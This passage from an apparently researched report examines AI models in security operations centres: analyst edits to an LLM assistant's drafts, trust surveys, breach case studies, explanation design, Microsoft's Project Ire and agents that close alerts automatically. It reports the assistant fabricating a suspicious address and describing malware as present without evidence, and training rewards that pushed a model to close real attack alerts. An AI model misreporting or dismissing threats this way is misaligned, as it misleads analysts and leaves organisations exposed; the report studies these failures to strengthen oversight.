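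Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same detection rule. The rule matches the default address pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Some attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students at this university run their own devices, and it's normal for them to set up a tunnel. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool to look it up.

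In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant's draft labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear machine error. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a public service that shows users their internet address. Some information-stealing malware does the same, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such program as background reading. The assistant wrote its report as though that program were on the computer, even though it had found no matching activity.

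The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an IP address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those, the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic. The assistant and the analyst could both have been right, because traffic can be a real attack and still need no response. Training a detector on such verdicts would teach it to classify blocked attacks as harmless.

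Analysts also removed the recommended action from 34 tickets, 24 with a draft verdict of uncertain and 10 with a draft verdict of malicious. They usually kept the rest of the report. In two cases the action was unnecessary because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had dropped the traffic. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket where an analyst added a stronger action than the assistant had recommended.

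When analysts closed an uncertain draft as benign, they also deleted the assistant's caveats. The report is cleaner, but a colleague who reads it after a later attack can't tell that the evidence was ambiguous.

Analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, which is the most worrying part of the record. The drafts may all have been correct, but if one in 20 was wrong, analysts approved about two real attacks as benign. Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern about analysts trusting AI too much, since people modified verdicts and caught mistakes. The record supports this for malicious and uncertain drafts, but it contains no example of an analyst rejecting a benign one.

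### Why analysts began to use it

Hardly anyone used the assistant for the first four weeks. Its early drafts gave lookup results as text, which analysts were unwilling to accept even when correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind the lookups. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports, and a text-only model could not fabricate them as it could a sentence about an address's reputation.

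Analysts ran 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four on record. The median overlap between draft and filed report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%. A report written from scratch scores about 50% on this measure. Only three tickets came before the change, so the comparison of overlap is weak evidence. The rise in use is harder to dismiss, and the researchers noticed a shift in attitude at the time, but other things changed too. Analysts wrote their own instructions for the assistant, and in July the researchers added a new default report layout. Median overlap was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original ones.

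A screenshot can prove that the assistant looked something up, but not that it drew the right conclusion. In the case of the information-stealing program, the assistant looked up the linked sample on VirusTotal, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant.

In the one fabrication that analysts caught, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Such questions were rare, as analysts sent a follow-up message of any kind on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

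The three main users said that the assistant saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. The evidence is weak because the SOC had no timings for manual work, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates. One analyst estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket and took a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant. Another estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took 20.6 minutes with the assistant. The measured times include interruptions, so the real effort may have been lower.

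### Why agreement doesn't measure accuracy

Nobody independently established the correct verdicts for the 108 tickets, so the 36 changed verdicts may include new mistakes as well as corrections, and the 72 unchanged ones may include errors that both the analyst and the assistant made. As in Microsoft's phishing trial, a matching verdict doesn't prove that the analyst followed the machine.

Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, which can affect its measured accuracy. Suppose its verdicts are right on 95% of routine alerts and 60% of unusual ones. It would be right 92% of the time if analysts brought it 100 routine alerts and 8 unusual ones, but 78% of the time on an evenly split queue. Analysts may have avoided bringing it alerts they expected it to handle badly, or brought it the ones they found hardest, and the published figures don't show which.

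The participants were also unusual, because the SOC's managers gave access only to people they considered experienced, to reduce the chance that analysts would miss wrong information. The assistant had no official approval, so people used it at their own risk and had reason to be careful. The researchers had also built the tool and worked beside the people they studied. The researchers could measure accuracy by having other analysts rejudge a random sample of the tickets without seeing the drafts, and they suggest a similar check as a next step.

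### What analysts ask a chatbot

The assistant supplied a verdict whether or not the analyst wanted one, but analysts using an ordinary chatbot rarely ask for one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

| Purpose of the query | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
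| Writing or editing text | 22% |
| Understanding or writing code, scripts and search patterns | 11% |
| Asking whether something is malicious or a threat | About 4% |

The last row overlaps with the others because the researchers classified requests for a verdict separately. Only 3% of the 950 queries about commands were requests for a verdict, and they came from seven analysts. In a typical query, the analyst asked what a command does.

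Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context that let them decide for themselves. That may be true, but the study's setup gave analysts other reasons not to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. Without access to the logs, a model can explain a command well but has little basis for judging whether the command belongs on a particular machine.

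An explanation can also influence an analyst's verdict when the analyst hasn't asked the model for one. GPT-4's answers about commands often gave a likely purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who reads that a command tries to log in without a password has received something close to a verdict. The 4% therefore counts only the times people asked the model to decide, and its explanations may have affected other decisions too.

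In the logs, one analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, the second a misclassification. Two others ran into apparent errors but kept using it for months. The study has no data on how accurate the model or the analysts were. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, plans a follow-up that covers two years and includes the analysts' own accounts of their experience.

### What people say about trust

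Practitioners usually describe themselves as cautious. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals, and only 19% reported a high degree of trust in AI recommendations. One respondent trusted AI "for correlation, not for action". Yet 84% said that AI had filtered or reduced irrelevant alerts, and one respondent said that it removed 80% of the "junk".

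These answers are hard to reconcile, because a team that lets software remove an alert before anyone sees it has accepted a benign verdict without checking it. People who say that a human must verify everything may be thinking only of the alerts that remain. The survey can't show how common this is, because it recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and let them decide what counted as AI. It's also unclear which respondents the 84% covers, since only 68% worked for organisations that used AI in security.

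Practitioners also react more strongly to false alarms than to misses. For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people in 2021 and 2022 who used, managed or built tools for classifying malware, network traffic and similar threats. The interviewees said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but not one that missed attacks, because every tool misses some attacks and other tools can catch them.

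This is sensible if the tools make different mistakes. But misses often go unnoticed, so a team that chooses tools by the errors it sees will tend to favor those that raise few alerts. Several participants also opposed letting machine-learning tools act alone, and one wanted "a human to be the final button pusher". Another objected to being told that a verdict was 72% certain, because in security "you want to be right or you want to be wrong". If a team hides such scores for this reason, its analysts can't use them to see which verdicts most need checking.

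*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports more recent interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Their main fear was that as they delegated more, over-reliance would lead to missed attacks. They were still very willing to adopt the models and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives, so stated distrust is a poor predictor of whether a SOC will use a tool.

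The largest recent survey asked how often AI had been wrong. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, polled 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners, with sponsorship from 14 companies that include Microsoft and Google. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports how many times in the past year an AI security tool had led respondents' teams in the wrong direction:

| Times misled | Share of respondents |
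|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Unknown or no use of AI | 4% |

These figures aren't error rates, because they don't account for how many times each team used AI. Ten bad suggestions in a year would be a 50% error rate for a team that asked for 20, but 0.05% for one that asked for 20,000. Respondents could also count only the mistakes they had discovered. Just 25% tracked the AI's recall, so some of the 32% who said they were "never" misled may have been misled without knowing it.

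Trust also depended on the task. Of the practitioners surveyed, 49% would trust AI to classify threats without human involvement, 37% to triage alerts and 30% to confirm that a threat is real. Bromiley told Help Net Security that people should verify a tool's output in proportion to how much harm a mistake would do, but that most teams don't collect the data needed to learn when to doubt it.

What analysts say about a tool can differ from how they use it, even within one team. One analyst at the university SOC wanted to see how its assistant, the Companion, had reached its conclusions before trusting it more. Near the end of the study, a colleague told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That remark shows dependence on the tool for gathering evidence, but only the filed reports can show whether the colleague was still overruling its verdicts.

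### Correct detections that didn't stop the attack

The 3CX attack is the clearest case of people distrusting a correct detection. 3CX makes telephone software for businesses. The security company SentinelOne says its product began detecting malicious behaviour in 3CX's desktop app in large numbers on 22 March 2023. The app came from 3CX and carried its valid digital signature, so a false alarm seemed likely, and customers discussed that possibility on 3CX's forum. A week later, another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported malicious activity from the app. The next day, 3CX confirmed the problem and told customers to uninstall the app. Attackers had broken into 3CX and added malware to the app before the company signed it.

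A security team at the American retailer Target reviewed a warning and decided not to act on it. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, reconstructs the breach, partly from press reports. By 30 November 2013, attackers had put card-stealing malware on Target's tills and were installing more malware to move the data out. Target's FireEye detection system raised alerts about this second set before the data began to leave on 2 December. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December, after the thieves had taken millions of card numbers.

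Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. The team overrode the tool, but the public record doesn't show why. The team may have distrusted the tool, had too many other alerts, or lacked a rule for when to escalate.

Distrust played little visible part at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), gives this sequence:

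1. On 18 March 2021, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet that had arrived by email.
2. On 31 March, antivirus software on the same computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The HSE had set the software to monitor, not to block, so the tools kept running.
3. On 13 May, the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers.
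4. Early on 14 May, the attackers launched the ransomware.

The HSE had only about 15 cybersecurity staff, and no senior manager had overall responsibility for cybersecurity. A more convincing explanation of the first detection would have made no difference if nobody was assigned to read it. Blocking mode or a person with the duty and authority to isolate the computer might have helped. At 3CX's customers, by contrast, people read the detections, and better evidence might have persuaded them sooner.

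These incidents can't show how often overrides do harm. They became famous because the detections were correct and the damage was large. Nobody publishes reports on the many times analysts rightly dismiss warnings about harmless programs.

### When local knowledge helps

The university analysts and 3CX's customers reasoned in similar ways. The analysts knew that students often set up tunnels, and the customers knew that the app came from a supplier they used. Both facts made it more likely that an alert was false, but neither ruled out an attack, because malware can use a tunnel on a student's laptop, and the tampered 3CX app also came from the supplier.

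A local fact justifies an override when that fact would probably be absent in a real attack. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 detections on signed programs from established suppliers is real. A customer who dismisses them all will be right 999 times but miss every real one. Checking the signature again doesn't help, because the tampered program has a valid one too. Comparing the new version's network connections with the old version's could help, since the malware has to contact its operators. In the tunnel cases, an analyst could ask the student whether they had set up the tunnel.

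The same distinction applies when a detector flags one of a company's own administrative tools. An analyst who clears the file because "our administrators use this" is relying on a reason that fits an attack equally well, since intruders often use the same tools. An attack is much less likely if the analyst finds that an administrator ran the tool at that time for a planned job. A hash that matches the company's own build shows that nobody altered the file afterwards, but it would not reveal malware that attackers inserted before the build, as they did at 3CX.

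## Presenting a verdict so that an analyst can check it

Suppose a review screen reads "Malicious, 94%: this program injects code into another process." That is persuasive, because malware often hides by running inside a legitimate program. But the analyst can't tell whether the software observed the injection or guessed it from the list of Windows functions the program uses. A checkable explanation would say where to look, as in this invented example:

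- **Code:** the function at address 0x401A30 opens another process, reserves memory in it (VirtualAllocEx), copies data there (WriteProcessMemory) and starts a thread to run it (CreateRemoteThread).
- **Sandbox record:** twelve seconds into the run, the program did this to explorer.exe, the Windows desktop program. The log includes the 4,096 bytes it copied.

The analyst can open the function, find the log entry and examine the copied bytes. This confirms the behaviour but does not prove the verdict, because debuggers and some security products also write into other processes. The analyst still has to work out what the copied code does.

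Benign verdicts are harder to check than malicious ones because they claim that something is absent. "No malicious behaviour found" could follow a thorough search or a sandbox run in which the program quit after one second. The screen can at least show how long the program ran, whether it was packed and which functions a model read. In the test by Sava and colleagues, even the best-scoring model left most of an average program unread, so a list of the skipped functions would give an analyst somewhere to start.

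### Showing the verdict before or after the analyst's own

An analyst who sees the machine's "benign" verdict before examining the file may look mainly for signs that fit it, or stop looking sooner. An analyst who records an independent verdict first can compare it with the machine's. No security experiment seems to have compared the two orders, so the evidence comes from other fields.

The most relevant experiment is in Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations they saw contained a planted error. One group answered before seeing each recommendation and then gave a final answer. The other group saw the recommendation before answering and could then review its answer.

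The group that judged first had 91% higher odds of a correct final answer when the advice was misleading, and 18% lower odds when it was right. The second difference wasn't statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may still reduce accuracy when the advice is right.

This drawback matters because a usable detector is right much more often than Yan's recommendations were. Suppose the same odds ratios applied to the analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts in Bono's phishing trial. For every 100 "not malicious" verdicts, 95 of them correct, judging first would prevent about 0.8 misses and add about 2.4 false alarms. The analysts would make more mistakes overall, but at the earlier costs of 1,000 for a miss and 100 for a false alarm, they would still save about 520, before counting any extra review time. The odds ratios come from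 trainee teachers, so a team would need to test this on security analysts.

Other research suggests that order matters. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, found that three designs that made people engage with a decision reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after.

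Hiding the verdict behind a button may not be enough to improve an analyst's decisions. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it in 27% of cases, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. They tended to follow the advice more when they had asked for it.

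Analysts who complete a full review before seeing the machine's verdict can't use that verdict to save time. As a compromise, they can record a provisional verdict after a first quick look, then see the machine's verdict before any deeper analysis. If recording each provisional verdict takes 20 seconds, the 243 files deferred each day in the staffing example would add about 80 minutes to the team's daily work.

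The machine's verdict should also be independent of the analyst's, because a language model that reads the analyst's opinion first may simply repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. A malware pipeline should therefore store the model's verdict before the analyst discusses the file with the model.

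### Showing a confidence figure

A calibrated probability can help an analyst decide which verdicts to check most carefully. It can also mislead an analyst who ignores the costs of errors. A file with a 20% chance of being malicious is probably benign, but at the costs above, that chance is well over the 9% threshold for blocking unreviewed files. The screen could show that threshold next to the probability.

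*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a display of this kind but tests it only in simulation, using fixed rules in place of analysts looking at three different screens. The simulation ran two classifiers on a public set of network records and counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule standing in for the analyst | Logistic regression: misses / false alarms | Random forest: misses / false alarms |
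|---|---|---|
| Baseline: escalate at a score of 0.5 | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| "Misaligned" display: escalate at 0.7 | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| "Aligned" display: escalate at a calibrated 0.09 | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

The large drop in misses comes from replacing the threshold and calibrating the scores, and the simulation doesn't separate their effects. It also assumes that people who see the aligned display follow its recommendation. The aligned rule escalates alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 as a precaution, but this has no effect because they are already above the 0.09 threshold.

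The "misaligned" result is less consistent than the paper suggests. With the random forest, misses rose by only 109 and the total cost fell slightly. The aligned rule also creates more work. With logistic regression, it escalates 28,844 more alerts than the baseline, which would take about 480 hours at one minute each. The simulation is a good argument for choosing thresholds by cost, but it gives no evidence about how analysts respond to a confidence display.

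Experiments with people outside security have had mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that 373 people judging whether written statements were lies departed further from a model's judgement when it was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who ignored the model and answered near the middle would also be furthest from its most extreme scores. People may also hesitate to call someone a liar, which is much less of a concern when judging a file.

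### Wording and runs of confident alerts

Wording can convey confidence even without a number. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, asked people to triage simulated SOC alerts that came with an AI tool's recommendations on priority and severity, some of them deliberately misleading. The participants were familiar with technical systems and alert screens, but not all were SOC analysts. The software recorded decisions, response times and overrides, and participants explained some of their choices aloud.

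Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones. Frequent high-confidence recommendations sped up the shift towards automatic acceptance. Participants who saw errors early kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved.

Malamas and Koutras report no number of participants, effect sizes or statistical tests, so it is unclear whether these effects are large or trivial. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour, so assertive and hedged wording probably appeared on different alerts, and the alerts with assertive wording may have been easier to judge. For the same reason, it is unclear how only some participants could have encountered early errors, though perhaps only some noticed them.

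The findings are plausible enough to justify a better test that shows each alert to some analysts with assertive wording and to others with hedged wording, assigned at random. In the meantime, a team can match the wording to the evidence without adding review time. For example, the screen should use different wording for an injection the sandbox recorded and for imported functions that could be used for injection.

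### Choosing an explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation on simulated SOC alerts. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each judged four alerts per style. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address weren't on a list of known threats.

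| | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Confidence plus optional reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactuals may have helped because they point to a fact worth checking, such as whether the address is on the list. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

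The study can't show whether any explanation was better than none, because every alert had one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong, or how accurate people were when the recommendations were right and when they were wrong, so an explanation style could have scored well by persuading people to follow a mostly correct tool. Rajhans counts every changed answer, whether or not the change corrected a mistake. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

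Analysts' preferences are better documented. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, with a median of four years' experience. They showed survey respondents pictures of dashboards with different explanations, and some interviewees commented on explanations written by a language model.

Analysts wanted a short summary, the suspicious indicators and the next steps. They also wanted context from their own organisation, such as whether a user normally accessed a resource at that hour. Few mentioned using charts of how much each feature contributed to the score. Tier 1 analysts wanted brief explanations, while Tier 3 analysts wanted to see more of how the model worked.

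Rastogi and colleagues found that participants would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They present this as a strength of explanations, but it also means a persuasive explanation could lead an analyst to accept a wrong verdict. They didn't measure whether explanations improved decisions.

The paper's main theoretical claim is that trust rises with moderate detail and then falls when there is too much. But the interview scores it publishes, which are only a selection, keep rising with detail, averaging 4.8 out of 10 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The paper also describes a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper gives no sample size for the pilot, and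 trust that matches the model's confidence is misplaced when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong verdict.

There is less research on explanations for malware verdicts. *TraceRAG* (2025) asked specialists from Google's Android security team to rate machine-written reports on apps flagged as malware. Across 30 responses, they judged the report's verdict accurate in 16, judged it inaccurate in 5 and were unsure in 9. These ratings measure the specialists' opinions of the reports, not whether the reports helped them reach the right verdict.

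Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose checking explanations automatically. Their design translates the features that most influenced a detector's score into known malware behaviours, then compares these with the behaviours listed for the file in a reference dataset:

consistency = 2 × behaviours in both lists ÷ total entries in the two lists

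If the explanation suggests three behaviours, the reference lists five and two match, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 5), or 0.5. Alharbi and Syed have not yet reported results. They treat a high score as a sign that the explanation is plausible, not that it is correct, and they intend explanations to guide an inspection, not to serve as evidence. Their design never runs the file, so an explanation could suggest that a program can inject code but could not show that it did.

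### Attaching the raw evidence

The raw evidence for a malware verdict is the relevant code, the sandbox log, the file's signature and any data the program wrote or sent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations help when they lower the effort of engaging with a task. A link to the exact log entry lowers that effort far more than a link to a 200-page sandbox report.

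Analysts who can see the evidence may still not use it well. The screenshots that won over analysts at Banstola and colleagues' university SOC could still accompany a wrong conclusion, and many analysts in the phishing trial followed a wrong verdict even though they could see the whole email.

*Trusting the Tool* found a similar problem in language models checking code for security flaws. The researchers gave the models notes about the code, some of them false. When a note described a safety check that did not exist, printing the cited line of code beside the note made no difference, even though the line contradicted it. Checking each claim in a separate step and listing the ones that the code contradicted raised one model's accuracy on such cases from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

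People may respond differently from language models, but a malware pipeline could run this kind of check before an analyst opens the file. If an explanation includes the claim that the program injected code into explorer.exe, ordinary software can search the sandbox log for that event and mark the claim "found in log" or "not found in log". A claim not found in the log may still be true, because the program may have detected the sandbox, so the analyst should still see it with its label. In an earlier round of the same study, showing the model which claims had failed the check worked better than removing them.

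Checking evidence by hand takes much longer than reading a verdict. If an explanation makes five claims and each takes two minutes to verify, checking them all takes 10 of the 15 minutes assumed for an average review. The screen should therefore start with the claims that would change the verdict if they were false. Good organisation can save some of this time, as Kersten and colleagues' alert checklist did for real attacks.

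A tool can also point to evidence without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) suggests which information an analyst should examine next in a network alert. Its suggestions improved the results of simulated analysts, but in about 15 cases they led a simulated analyst to abandon a correct decision. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with malware analysts, who could use it to choose which functions to read first.

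## Letting software close cases without a person

An AI agent that can gather evidence for an analyst can also investigate a deferred case and close it by itself. Under *automatic closure of benign verdicts*, no person sees the cases that the software judged benign. This shrinks the queue immediately, but it also means that nobody notices malware that the software wrongly judged benign.

The best evidence on malware files comes from a Microsoft test on files that were waiting for experts. The other evidence in this section comes from SOC alerts and phishing emails.

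### How Project Ire investigates a file

In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that reverse-engineers a program without any information about its origin or purpose. It works as follows:

1. Automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining.
2. Other tools reconstruct the program's control flow graph, a map of the routes it can take through its own code.
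3. A language model works through the functions. It can call decompilers, sandboxes and a documentation search, and it summarises what each important function does.
4. Each result goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that lets a person trace how Ire reached its conclusion.
5. A validator can compare the claims in the report with this log and with statements written by Microsoft's own reverse engineers.
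6. Ire writes the final report and judges the file malicious or benign.

In one test, Ire examined a program that shut down antivirus software. It correctly identified the code that did this, but wrongly labelled another function as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later corrected the decompiler rules that caused the mistake.

This check is more useful for malicious verdicts than for benign ones. A validator can find overstated claims in a report, but if the model missed a malicious function, the report may contain no false claims.

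In its first test, on public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, Ire judged 90% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. It also gathered enough evidence against one sample from a sophisticated hacking group to justify blocking it automatically. According to Microsoft, no reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, had done that before.

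### The test on files awaiting experts

The second, much harder test used the nearly 4,000 files mentioned earlier that Microsoft's other automated tools couldn't classify. Ire worked alone. Its precision was 0.89, its recall 0.26 and its false positive rate 4%.

Microsoft didn't publish the number of malicious files, but these three rates determine it. If b is the malicious share of the queue and the 4% is a share of benign files, then:

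0.26b ÷ (0.26b + 0.04(1 − b)) = 0.89

This gives a b of about 0.55, or between 0.50 and 0.60 once rounding is taken into account. The 4% can't be a share of all the files, because the queue would then have to contain more malicious files than files. For a round 4,000 files, the counts would be roughly:

| | Flagged as malicious | Judged benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
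| Benign | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
| All files | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Automatically blocking all 650 files that Ire flagged would save analysts about 160 hours, at 15 minutes of review per file, but about 70 of the blocked files would be harmless programs.

Ire's benign verdicts were of little use on this queue. A file had a 55% chance of being malicious before Ire looked at it, and still had a 49% chance after Ire judged it benign. A person therefore still had to catch about 1,640 malicious files.

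If Microsoft had closed those 3,350 files and asked its experts to check only the files the agent flagged, the experts would have confirmed 89% of the flags and the agent would have looked excellent. Their checks would not have revealed its 1,640 misses.

A lower base rate makes the problem harder to notice. In the staffing example, Gemini 3.1 Pro defers 243 files a day, about 12 of them malicious. If Ire had the same error rates on that queue, it would flag about 12 files and judge the rest benign. Review time would fall from 61 hours a day to about 3, and 96% of the benign verdicts would be correct. But the files closed as benign would include 9 of the 12 malicious ones.

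Ire's 26% recall comes from files on which every other tool had already failed, so it doesn't describe performance on ordinary malware. But deferred files are difficult by definition, so results on easier files are little help in judging whether an agent can replace the analyst.

### Project Ire since the test

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published newer error rates. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* described a single success. Ire classified a file as malicious when only 1 of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal had detected it. A week later, 7 of 70 did. One function in the file was named as if it handled a network driver, but its code only made the malware start whenever the user logged on. Ire flagged the suspicious name but did not report that the program intercepted network traffic.

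The case shows that Ire can catch malware that most engines miss, but not how often, because the researchers found the file by searching for behavior like that of a known malware family and so already had good reason to suspect it.

Ire's disagreements with people are also hard to interpret. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, the Microsoft research manager Mike Walker describes several cases in which the agent contradicted a human expert and was right. To decide whose verdict should be final, a team would need to know how often the expert was right when they disagreed.

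In 2025, Microsoft planned to use Ire in Defender under the name Binary Analyzer. Microsoft's web page *Project Ire* still says that Ire "will ship as Binary Analyzer", even though the company has rewritten the page since early June 2026. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a November announcement of new Defender features, mentions neither name. Microsoft may already use Ire internally, and Ire may do much better with newer language models than it did in 2025. Until there are new figures, the 2025 test is a good reason not to close cases on Ire's benign verdicts without human review, but it is weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform.

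### A model that closed attacks along with false alarms

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, using simulated SOC alerts. Canale built an artificial company network modelled on what Google has published about its own. Detection software combined weak signals into 114 alerts over a day and a half. A language model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close those it judged benign.

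| | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite with limits on closure | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack. The last two columns differ because one attack can raise several alerts, and the attack disappears from the queue only when the model closes all of them.

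About a third of Gemini 4's closures were wrong. More than half of Canale's alerts were real, and the share of wrong closures would be far lower in an ordinary SOC, where a smaller proportion of alerts are real. If the model kept the same error rates there, it would still close the same share of real attacks, and the low share of wrong closures would make those misses harder to notice.

The limits in the last row allowed Flash-Lite to close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. These limits recovered six of the 17 lost attacks. A complete pipeline with better detection sent rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and let Gemini 4 close only the rest. In three simulated runs, this pipeline detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini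 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

In three further runs, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Across all runs, it lost 4 of 48, or about 8%, so the perfect first result was partly luck.

Redundant alerts explain much of the improvement. In the first three runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A deferred malware file may have no other alert, so if the agent closes the case, the next warning may come only when the program runs.

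### Training that rewards closing cases

Canale also trained a small model on alerts with known answers. After ordinary training on examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen. Reinforcement learning raised this rate in all six attempts, to between 43% and 86%.

The rewards may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected reward of 1 − 2p and sending it to an analyst 0.5p, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4.

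With the costs used earlier for malware, the pipeline should clear a case only if p is below 0.005 with a perfect reviewer, or below about 0.02 with an imperfect one. Canale couldn't confirm that the model had learned this incentive, and a trial with a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. Even so, a team training its own agent should first work out the closing threshold its rewards imply.

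### AIDA and the burden of proof for dismissal

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had more success by making it harder for an agent to dismiss an alert. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. Of the 1,247 alerts in their test set, 225 came from the attack. Each system started with one alert and had to search the logs for anything else it needed.

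In initial tests with GPT-4.1, five common ways of organising a language model's reasoning each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The model often searched the logs, found nothing and treated this as a sign that the alert was harmless. When no search returned a record, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

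AIDA, the system they built in response, divides the work:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to look for. Ordinary software runs the searches and records the results, including searches that found nothing.
2. The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary, which can't see the Strategist's reasoning, looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or is missing.
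4. The Judge decides the case or requests another round of searches.

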